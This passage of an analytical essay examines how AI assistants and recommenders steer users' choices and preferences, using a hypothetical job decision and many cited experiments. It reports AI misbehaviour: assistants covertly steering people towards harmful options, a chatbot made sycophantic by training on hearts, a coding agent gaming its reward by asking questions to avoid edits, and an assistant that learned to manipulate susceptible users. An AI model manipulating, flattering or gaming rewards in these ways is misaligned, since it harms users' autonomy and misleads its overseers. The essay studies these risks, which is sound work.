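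The experiment was small and used only one task and one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, and that almost a third of the analysts had two years or less of professional experience. All the analysts knew the methods but were new to farm advice. Specialists in that field might have resisted more, particularly on what to measure.

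### Advice with a harmful aim

In the book and farm experiments, people rarely stood to lose much by following the system. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that was meant to be bad. The 233 participants were given hypothetical problems about either spending or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the spending problems, one harmful option was a product that didn't exist and another was more than the person needed.

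Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant that tried to help. A second group had an assistant with hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had an assistant with the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the spending problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The rate was much lower with the neutral assistant, though the paper gives it as 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract. In the emotional problems, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates, so the hidden aim was enough to raise them.

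Most participants noticed little of the manipulation, and at least three quarters of every manipulated group described their assistant as helpful. In the spending problems, some participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, more often when the assistant used the tactics.

The researchers fixed the options in this study, so the assistants could influence people only through what they wrote. The conversations changed both how people rated the options and which one they ranked highest. Ratings are closer to a preference than a single choice is, but participants gave the new ones straight after the conversation, about problems they didn't really have. Ratings can also change without any change in what people want. For example, someone who comes to believe that an unnecessary subscription would save money will rate it higher.

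### Whether the instructions created the effect

The researchers in each of these experiments told the systems to steer people's choices, which an ordinary assistant might not do. The neutral chatbot in the book experiment had no significant effect compared with search, which supports this objection. Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the analysts' agents artificially strong preferences so that the influence would be large enough to measure, and they caution that it may be smaller in everyday work.

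Companies can give such instructions for commercial reasons, but models also favor some options without them. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs of the analysis task. This doesn't show that it would have argued for those options as persistently as an agent with an assigned preference. Arguing may be unnecessary, though, because an agent that carries out the work can proceed with its usual method unless someone objects. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, even though their agents openly argued for one side.

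A default shared by every agent could also matter more than one set at random. When coin flips set the preferences, some analysts' agents favoured yield per hectare and others favoured yield relative to costs, so the group remained divided. If every agent has the same preference, the influence no longer averages out. Mediafax describes the worry that, in science and public policy, several teams might appear to confirm one another's conclusions when they had only used the same model.

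An example from Anthropic shows how this can happen in personal matters without a sponsor or hidden instruction. Claude drafts a cover letter that emphasises qualifications the user isn't fully confident about, rather than the user's real motives, and the user sends it unchanged. Anthropic sees only part of users' lives in such conversations, so it can't confirm whether they were harmed. But Claude wrote both the letter and the reasons for hiring the user, which a job site that ranks vacancies doesn't do.

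The experiments therefore overstate what an assistant typically does in a conversation. They are better evidence of how little people resist when an assistant's suggestions favor one option, whatever the reason.

### Whether following a good argument costs anything

TecnoAndroid raises a different objection, that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument hasn't given up their intellectual autonomy. The farm experiment supports this objection well because the agent was honest and both methods were reasonable. An analyst who knows little about farming might sensibly accept either, just as people take advice from colleagues.

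Accepting advice can also improve the work. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. Those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Collins notes in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that AI assistance typically improves people's performance, but that the person and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone. So people may sometimes follow AI advice too little on questions with a right answer.

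The coin flips limit this defence. Most analysts who chose yield per hectare after hearing a good argument for it would have chosen the other measure, also after hearing a good argument, if the coin had landed the other way. Each argument may have been sound, but the analysts usually lacked a comparison of the two measures because the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently.

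This hardly matters when two methods answer the same question equally well, but the two productivity measures reflect different priorities. A cooperative short of land has reason to care about yield per hectare, while one short of money has reason to care about costs. Hanna's decision is almost entirely a matter of priorities. No expertise can establish that her career is worth more than her weekends, so a system that argues for only one side takes over the part of the decision that only she can make.

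People also follow AI suggestions that have no merit. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, participants admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. So a person may agree with an assistant without having been persuaded by a good argument.

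A fairer test of Hanna's autonomy would be whether she still preferred plan A after reading an equally strong case for plan C. The closest these experiments came to such a test was the disclosure at the end of the book study, when the researchers explained that they were studying manipulation by AI and identified the sponsored books. That gave participants a reason to distrust the chatbot's advice, but not an equally strong case for the books it had criticized.

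### Which system has more control

A recommender hides far more than an assistant does, since a large platform may hold billions of items and show a user only a tiny fraction. But the hidden items exist, and the user can search for them or follow someone else's link. If an assistant doesn't generate a plan C with a trial period, there may be no such plan anywhere for Hanna to find.

The two systems also persuade differently. The posts in a feed come from many people, who argue for different things and can't adapt to each reader. An assistant can argue for one plan throughout and respond to Hanna's doubts. The difference between 22.4% and 61.2% in the book study is the most direct measure of what this adds, but it applies only when someone has told the model to persuade.

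Conversation also gives users a defence. Hanna can ask an assistant for the best case against its first suggestion, which she can't do with a video feed. She can request a fourth plan, add her family to the criteria, or ask for the neutral comparison table that nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations in earlier tests. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose building similar safeguards into the agent, which could argue for every option or ask for the expert's view before giving its own. In 77% of the decisions in their experiment, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position.

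Asking people for their view first might help, though probably not enough. Analysts who had already disagreed with the agent adopted its option in 60% of cases, compared with 86% overall. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to form an opinion beforehand, so those analysts may have resisted more because they were more confident to begin with.

An assistant's ability to write options also helps users whose own list is too short. Hanna hadn't considered the trial period, and no ranking of existing job advertisements would have produced it. An assistant with this ability can add a better option when a user sees only two bad ones, but it can also narrow a wider choice to two bad options.

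On balance, assistants control the options more than recommenders do, at least for people who don't question what they receive. This makes steered choices more likely, but the effect on people's ends depends on what happens afterwards. On X, the algorithm's influence may have lasted because users kept following the accounts it had shown them. An assistant's influence lasts through the plan a person carries out. If Hanna moves for the hospital job, that choice will determine her colleagues, her evenings and her distance from the children, even if she never opens the assistant again. Her priorities could change in those circumstances, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

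## Many small choices and a few consequential ones

Hanna's video app shows her something new every few minutes, but she might ask an assistant about moving to another city only once or twice in her life. If recommenders change people through repetition, a single piece of advice should have little effect. The incentive to change her would be weaker too, since in the earlier example it took 17 showings before the recommender benefited from a new taste. This is reassuring only if change builds up slowly and people rarely consult assistants.

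### What repetition adds up to

Suppose each exposure closes a fraction *a* of the gap between a person's taste and what the system shows. After one exposure, 1 − a of the gap remains, after two (1 − a)², and so on. So n exposures close this share of the original gap:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a is 0.01, one exposure closes 1% of the gap, which nobody would notice. The six mountain-bike videos Hanna watched in one evening close about 6%, and a hundred close 63%. One conversation would need an a of 0.63 to have the same effect as those hundred videos.

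This drift model assumes that the system keeps pulling in the same direction. If Hanna's feed favours racing one day and cooking the next, the pulls partly cancel. The model also assumes that tastes don't recover. If her taste moves 1% of the way back to where it started after each video, the shift levels off at about half the gap, however many videos she watches. At 5%, it levels off at about a sixth.

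Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a richer model. They represent a user's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length 1, so the product p · q is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. After the system shows item q, the new preferences point in the direction of

p + η(p · q)q

where η, the step size, sets how strongly one item affects the user. Preferences move towards items the user likes and away from items the user dislikes. If the system shows one item over and over, the user's preferences converge on that item, or on its exact opposite if the user disliked it at first.

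For an item the user likes, this model gives almost the same numbers as the drift model. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the two arrows by 1 + η. With η = 0.01, a hundred showings reduce the tangent by 63%. A user who starts 60 degrees away from the item ends up 33 degrees away, and their liking for it rises from 0.5 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

The two models make different predictions about things people dislike. In the drift model, a stream of posts glorifying long working hours would gradually win Hanna over. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, if she already disliked the posts, they would make her dislike such hours even more.

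Dean and Morgenstern also consider people who become less sensitive with each item. If the first step is again 1% and later steps shrink in proportion to the number of items seen, a hundred showings close half the gap instead of 63%. With other settings, the first showing alone closes half the gap. This possibility weakens the case that rare advice is harmless, because someone facing an unfamiliar decision may have seen few items, and a single exposure has the largest effect at that stage.

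Repetition does not necessarily cause drift. Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can choose a mix of items whose effects on the user's tastes roughly cancel out, provided its catalogue is varied enough and the user's preferences are known. But these are models of how tastes might change, and researchers need long experiments to measure the actual rate.

### Effects that grow over months

Most experiments on online platforms last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what experts from 15 platforms and four universities have learned from longer experiments.

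Some effects kept growing. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this effect grew over more than four months. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In similar experiments at Google, effects rose steeply and then levelled off along an exponential curve, as the drift model predicts.

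The experts say that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. In the drift model, that means closing about 2.3% of the remaining gap each day. A two-week experiment would then capture only 28% of the eventual effect, and a seven-week experiment, like the one on X, about two thirds. Nobody has shown that political opinions follow the same curve. If they do, the shift in opinions on X would have grown somewhat with more time.

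Other effects shrank. A change to the notification badges on Pinterest increased daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Effects rarely changed direction, but one did at Facebook, which removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

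That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people come to want whatever a system repeatedly shows them. It fits better with people gradually tiring of poor material or losing trust in the feed. The other results measure only activity, which can build up for months without any change in what people value.

### How one video had effects for eight weeks

An effect can also last without repetition if the system learns from a user's response. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes what happened when the platform promoted these clips to a randomly chosen tenth of its users.

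For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the clips' scores. It removed the bonus for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed, so each person received at most one promoted clip. The platform shows the average user about 400 videos a day.

The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 people, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night that week than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. The researchers estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw one because of the campaign. Eight weeks after the campaign, the whole group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

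Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned something about these users from the reminder. It had rarely shown some of them celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would like such videos until the reminder provided it. The recommender then showed them more games, anime and sport, which were common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos, and less news and fewer videos about books.

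On this explanation, users' tastes stayed the same and the system collected more information about those tastes. The researchers reject simple persuasion because the effect outlasted the campaign and spread to unrelated types of video. Their evidence doesn't rule out every change in the users, though. A new habit of staying up late, for example, might explain part of the lasting effect. People also played a larger share of what the app showed them in almost every category, which could mean that the feed suited them better or that they had become keener viewers. The feed changed little. Games, which increased most, went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%.

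Whichever explanation is right, a single interaction can have lasting consequences if a system records the response and acts on it. If Hanna's assistant records after their first conversation that she is ambitious, it may build that judgement into every later plan.

### Whether high stakes make people careful

People take more care over big decisions than over which video to watch, and this is the strongest reason to expect planning assistants to have less influence than recommender systems. Before accepting the hospital job, Hanna would probably talk to her sister, visit the city and take a night to think about it.

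Usage data partly support this expectation. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, which Claude had sorted by how much was at stake. Between the most trivial tasks and the high-stakes ones, the average conversation length rose from 6.5 to 12.4 turns, and the share of users who took Claude's output without changing it fell from 21% to 13%.

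However, users did less to challenge or change the output when the stakes were highest. They substantially reworked it in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. A more favourable interpretation is that users were right to ask, since someone who doesn't understand a contract can't usefully rewrite it. But a person who relies on the assistant to explain its own advice still hasn't had a second opinion.

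In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents wanted AI to do much of a task but leave the consequential decisions or final approval to them. They were more willing to hand over routine work entirely. In 76.8% of responses about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of those about translation, they described AI completing the task on its own.

Keeping the decision helps less if people don't yet know what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that developers wrongly treat users as experts who have complete preferences and only need someone to ask about them. Their alternative, a model called CoPref, describes a user who begins with preferences about a few features of a decision and forms more during the conversation. It divides these features into three types:

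- *Search features*, such as price, which a person can judge as soon as someone asks.
- *Experience features*, which a person can judge only after seeing examples.
- *Credence features*, which a person can judge only after an explanation from someone with more knowledge.

For Hanna, the salary is a search feature, daily life on a new ward is an experience feature, and the rules of the hospital's pension scheme are a credence feature.

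The researchers tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person considered ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

If people need help to form preferences about a sweater, they probably also need it for a decision that would change their lives. An assistant that provides the examples and explanations could then influence what they come to want, even in a single conversation. Hanna may form a different preference about the new city if the assistant uses the example of a colleague who was promoted there within two years than if it uses one who missed her family and went home.

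The sweater study doesn't show that this happens, because it didn't test whether different examples led to different preferences. CoPref rules out the possibility by giving each simulated user a fixed ideal item. The agent can only help the user discover which features of that item they want, and a preference never changes once formed. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable. Hanna may have no fixed ideal to discover, since how she will feel about living alone in a new city could depend partly on how she comes to think about it.

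Current agents may not shape preferences very well in this way. Saracay and colleagues tested five leading models as shopping assistants for simulated users, and none helped users find the right item more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to develop them over five turns. Agents often left users knowing too little about what they wanted. This is a failure to help, but it also suggests that a brief conversation may leave many preferences unformed.

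Rare decisions are also hard to learn from. If Hanna dislikes a video, she knows within seconds, and she has hundreds of chances to choose a better one. If she moves for the hospital job, she may need a year to judge the decision. By then someone else may be living in her old flat, and she may never face a similar choice where she could apply what she learned.

### Undecided voters and experienced judges

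Research on older decision aids offers a way to separate the effects of repetition, high stakes and unformed views. Voters use search engines to learn about a choice they make every few years. Judges make serious decisions frequently, and in some courts they receive risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date.

Search rankings can quickly change the choices of undecided people. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein and Li tried the same method with people who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Participants spent up to 15 minutes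 using an imitation of Google, and for two thirds of them the highest-ranked results favoured one side.

The number of people who took the favoured side rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the three experiments. These percentages are relative to the number who already took that side, which makes the changes look larger than they are. In the experiment on AI, 124 of the 246 people who saw biased results chose the favoured side beforehand and 155 did afterwards, so the share rose from 50% to 63%.

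*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) tested repetition directly. In 2016, undecided American voters searched three times for information about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and the results favoured the same candidate each time. Support for that candidate was 14.3% higher after the first search, 20.2% higher after the second and 22.6% higher after the third. The second search added 5.9 points and the third 2.4, so each gain was about 41% of the one before. The drift model predicts this pattern if a is about 0.59.

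The first search therefore produced nearly two thirds of the total shift. The shifts were larger in similar experiments with simulated posts on X and a simulated voice assistant, and the first exposure accounted for more than 70% of the total. Repetition increased the effect, but undecided people shifted with very little repetition.

The effect is probably smaller in a real election than in these experiments. Participants answered the questions immediately after searching and could not consult friends, news or rival campaigns in between. Critics have questioned Epstein's measure of influence and argued that other sources of information could easily outweigh a biased ranking. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found a shift of 39.0% in a study that included 3,600 people from 39 countries, but a smaller shift when they alerted users to the bias.

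People's choices clearly changed in these experiments, but the researchers didn't measure whether people's goals changed too. They asked people whom they would vote for and how much they liked and trusted each candidate. A voter who wants cheaper healthcare can switch candidates after reading about their plans without changing that goal.

Judges have proved much harder to influence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment that tested the effect of risk scores by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge received them. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

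One reason is that judges often disregard the recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) discusses two American examples. In Kentucky, a risk tool that was meant to reform bail didn't increase releases overall. Judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew. In Virginia, judges systematically departed from a risk tool's recommendations. This helped at least the young defendants, who would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool.

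Like the search experiments, this evidence is about choices rather than ends. It shows whom judges released and how long they imprisoned people, but not whether years of seeing risk scores made judges care more about public safety and less about liberty. The scores could gradually change how a judge thinks about the job without changing the judge's decisions much, or the reverse.

Judges deal with risk scores repeatedly and still resist them, while undecided voters changed their minds after one search. This suggests that repetition and high stakes may matter less than how settled a person's views are. But the cases also differ in other ways. Judges get a number and a recommendation, whereas a search engine leads voters to whole pages of argument. Judges also have to answer for their decisions, and they know things about a case that the score leaves out.

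Hanna resembles both groups. Like the voters, she is new to the decision and hasn't made up her mind. But she already knows how much she values her weekends with the children, so an assistant would probably influence her view of the new city more easily than her feelings about those weekends.

### How often people consult assistants

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI daily. Much of this use is trivial, but among the conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess, Claude classified 44% as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes.

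Anthropic (2026), which supplied the data, summarises this as over half of Claude conversations. The share of all conversations is closer to 37%, because about a third involved no task to assess. The definition of "consequential" is also wide. It covers tasks that affect other people, are hard to undo or could cause serious financial or operational harm, so a routine business document might qualify. Legal and financial questions ranked highest, with about 24% classified as high-stakes, while personal health and lifestyle advice ranked near the bottom.

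The labels are uncertain. The researchers tested each question on ten public conversations and revised the wording until Claude's answers matched their own, but for privacy reasons they couldn't read the conversations in the main sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even with little evidence. Because the sample counts conversations rather than people, it shows that serious requests are common, but not how often the same person returns with another.

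Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did follow the same people over time. Their 992 participants talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received no personal information.

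The researchers asked whether personalisation would make people feel closer to the model and rely on it more, and found no clear sign of either on their main measures. Most of the changes came with repeated use and were similar in all three groups. People felt slightly closer to the model each day, considered it slightly more competent and useful, and became slightly more willing to follow its advice. Closeness averaged around 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last.

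After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the group without personalisation, though the gap had narrowed by the end. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model presumptuous if it already seems to know them.

By the fifth day, people also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Those whose model either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. This matters for the argument that people seek outside opinions when the stakes are high, because if Hanna gets used to discussing her family with an assistant, she may be less inclined to talk to a friend before deciding about the job.

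Every group talked with a model, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of taking part for five days and answering the same questions each day. It also didn't measure whether people's values changed. Their readiness to take advice did increase, which could make later conversations more influential. In the drift model, *a* would then grow with use instead of staying constant, whereas Dean and Morgenstern considered steps that shrink.

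### One plan as many small approvals

Personal agents make it harder to treat advice as a rare event. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes OpenAI's dots as always-on systems. They can work in the background and contact the user with questions or decisions. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they take on ongoing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. The company's examples include watching for flats that fit the user's budget and preferences, and resolving a scheduling conflict.

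Suppose Hanna accepts the hospital job for a six-month trial and plans to spend all 26 weekends at home. She asks an agent to handle the practical arrangements. In the second week, it suggests that she agree to a colleague's request to swap shifts, which would take up one weekend. Later it suggests a training course on a Saturday, then a cheaper train ticket that would get her home too late to see the children. Each suggestion is sensible, and she approves ten of them, so she gives up ten of her 26 weekends without ever having decided to give up that many.

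The agent can cause this without a hidden aim, simply by judging each suggestion separately on whether it saves money or helps Hanna at work. The analysts who worked with Claude Code were in a similar position, since their small choices of method largely settled their final recommendation. If living this way gradually changes Hanna's priorities too, the drift model applies to a decision she thought she had made once.

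Frequent approvals also give her more opportunities to notice. Suppose that each time the agent asks, there is a 5% chance that she stops and thinks about where the plan is heading. By the same formula as before, she has a 40% chance of doing so at least once over ten requests. If the agent treats her approval of the first shift swap as permission for all the others, the chance is only 5%.

OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. Most people would welcome this, since few want to confirm the same thing repeatedly. But a shift swap doesn't look important by itself. The user also has to approve every purchase, but Hanna could check the price of each train ticket without noticing how few weekends she was spending at home.

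Hanna has some ways to prevent this. Users can see what a dot is working on, delete tasks and write their own rules about which actions need approval. She could tell hers to ask before it suggests anything that would take up a weekend. Better still, she could ask for a monthly count of the weekends she has spent at home, compared with the number she planned. She could then judge the plan as a whole again and decide whether she had changed her mind or merely approved a long series of reasonable requests.

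## Learning from many users and advising one

Hanna could see where her own plan was heading from a monthly count of weekends. To learn whether her agent generally pushes people towards work, she would have to compare its effects on thousands of users. Companies that run recommenders make such comparisons constantly, and they use what they learn from one user to change what they show others. This ability may help explain how recommenders influence people. An assistant seems to lack it, since it advises one person about their own life.

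### How other people's clicks predict Hanna's

Recommenders often predict one person's response from the responses of similar people, a method called collaborative filtering. In a simple version, the system measures how closely other viewers' histories match Hanna's. It then averages their responses to a video she hasn't seen, giving closer matches more weight:

prediction = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

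Here m is how well a viewer matches Hanna, and r is 1 if that viewer watched the video and 0 if not. Suppose two viewers who match her at 0.9 and 0.6 watched a certain race, and a third who matches her at 0.1 skipped it. The prediction is 1.5/1.6, or about 0.94, so the app shows her the race. Larger systems usually use the pooled data to learn a list of numbers for each user and each item, then multiply the two lists to predict a response, much like the product u · x in the earlier model of preferences.

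Collaborative filtering predicts what people will do, but not how a change to the product would affect their behavior. Companies measure that with A/B tests, in which they give different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results.

### An effect that only the company can see

Suppose half of users accept a certain kind of offer, and a new wording raises the share to 51%. A company wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm if the wording has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the one-point change if it is real. The number of users it needs in each group is

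n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two requirements. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, n is about 39,200. A large platform can easily find that many people. If it then shows the better wording to 100 million users, it gains a million acceptances.

Hanna may make a dozen large decisions in her life. A one-percentage-point change would alter 0.12 of them on average, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 1.7. Even a huge effect would be hard for her to establish by counting. If an assistant raised the probability of a certain choice from 50% to 100%, she would still need, by the formula, about eight decisions with the assistant and eight without it. She could never use her own history to detect a small, steady push, though she might notice a one-sided argument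 by reading it carefully.

### What assistants learn from their users

An assistant's developer can use many people's reactions to change how it advises Hanna. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users could react to a reply with a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

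Meta tested three versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more than the one not trained for them. At one heart per thousand messages, that is one extra heart in about 3,600 messages, so the researchers could detect the change only in pooled data. The chatbot had become more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores had fallen. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

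*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent on users' responses. The company turns those responses into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. In one test, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

The agent also learned an unwanted habit of asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Each question could have looked sensible to an individual programmer, but the engineers found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code across all users.

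Such fast learning may be uncommon. In a post about its autocomplete model, Cursor calls its approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or judgements from paid raters, and release new models every few months. But slower training can also pool users' reactions. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up ratings to train a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. A shared model can also treat users differently. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to manipulate only susceptible users.

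Life decisions are harder to learn from than hearts or code because the provider may never find out whether Hanna moved, let alone whether she was glad she did. It can see whether she liked the advice and came back, so it can more easily learn to please people like her than to change what they do. A large provider does have enough users to run a test like the one above. Users asked for career advice in about 1.5% of the 639,000 conversations in Anthropic's sample. At that rate, a provider could fill both groups of the test with about five million users, and ChatGPT has more than a billion each week.

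### Knowing many people or knowing one

An assistant could also gain influence from what it knows about Hanna herself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested both sources of influence. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and most discussed an issue with a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

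The researchers learned from many people by training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for two open models and by about 0.6 points for commercial ones.

The researchers personalized the models' responses by giving them each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. Across all methods, this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. Learning from other people's conversations helped the open models far more than knowing the individual did. For the commercial models, the two gains were too similar to rank.

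A financial experiment from September 2026 seems to contradict this. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. They chose stocks that investors could reasonably rank in any order and assigned the AI a ranking to defend. The AI used the same evidence with everyone, but for half of the participants it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age or income.

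With this personal context, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Participants partly noticed this, rating the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 without the context. Their ratings of its trustworthiness and correctness didn't detectably change. Matching the AI's style of speech to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

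The two results conflict less than they appear to. Participants in the financial experiment also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100, which is closer to Hackenburg and colleagues' measure of opinion. On average, the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices moved in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without it. With only 240 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more on this measure, so it can't rule out an effect much larger than the one in politics. Personal context may mainly change close decisions. But this is one experiment on one task, and the effect on rankings needs to be replicated.

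The type of personal detail may matter too. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to make a fictional decision about a city's flood-defence budget. An assistant argued against the experts' recommendation, and for some people it explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. On their own, the analogies made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on final decisions. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with or without the analogies.

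Age and income can be reasons to prefer a safer stock, but a hobby gives nobody a reason to oppose a flood budget. Similarly, an assistant is unlikely to persuade Hanna to accept the job by explaining the pension scheme in terms of bicycle gears. It might persuade her by arguing that the higher salary would pay for the children to visit her.

Other evidence is mixed or thin. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated use mattered more than personalisation. A file on Hanna may therefore make an assistant slightly more persuasive,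 and perhaps more so when her decision is close, but the assistant can influence her without one.

### Narrower choices or more similar ones

Pooled learning can also change how much people differ from one another. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports a two-week test that Spotify ran in 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The other saw ten that a model had chosen for each person, based mainly on the music they had played.

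The personalised list increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₖ ln sₖ)

where each s is the share of plays in one category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their plays equally among four categories scores ln 4, or about 1.39. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised list. At the same time, a measure of how much listeners differed from one another was 6% higher.

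Both effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the test ended, so the recommendations seem to have influenced what people played without lastingly changing their tastes. But two weeks is a short time, and Spotify varied how often it showed podcasts in the following months, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

AI agents show a similar trade-off when they choose for people. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) used old Facebook data from 1,000 people to create pairs of pages that each person already followed. GPT-4o picked one page from each pair, either with a profile of the person or with no information about them. Both agents favoured popular pages more than random picks from the same pairs did. The agent without a profile favoured them more strongly, but the agent with a profile reduced the variety of each person's choices more.

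In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents chose from the same lists on their behalf, so the researchers could compare the two sets of choices.

| Comparison | Variety within one person's choices | How unusual or different the choices were |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify: personalised list, compared with popular list | Lower | Higher |
| Columbia: generic agent, compared with people's own choices | Higher | Much lower |
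| Columbia: personalised agent, compared with people's own choices | Lower by one measure, unchanged by another | Higher |

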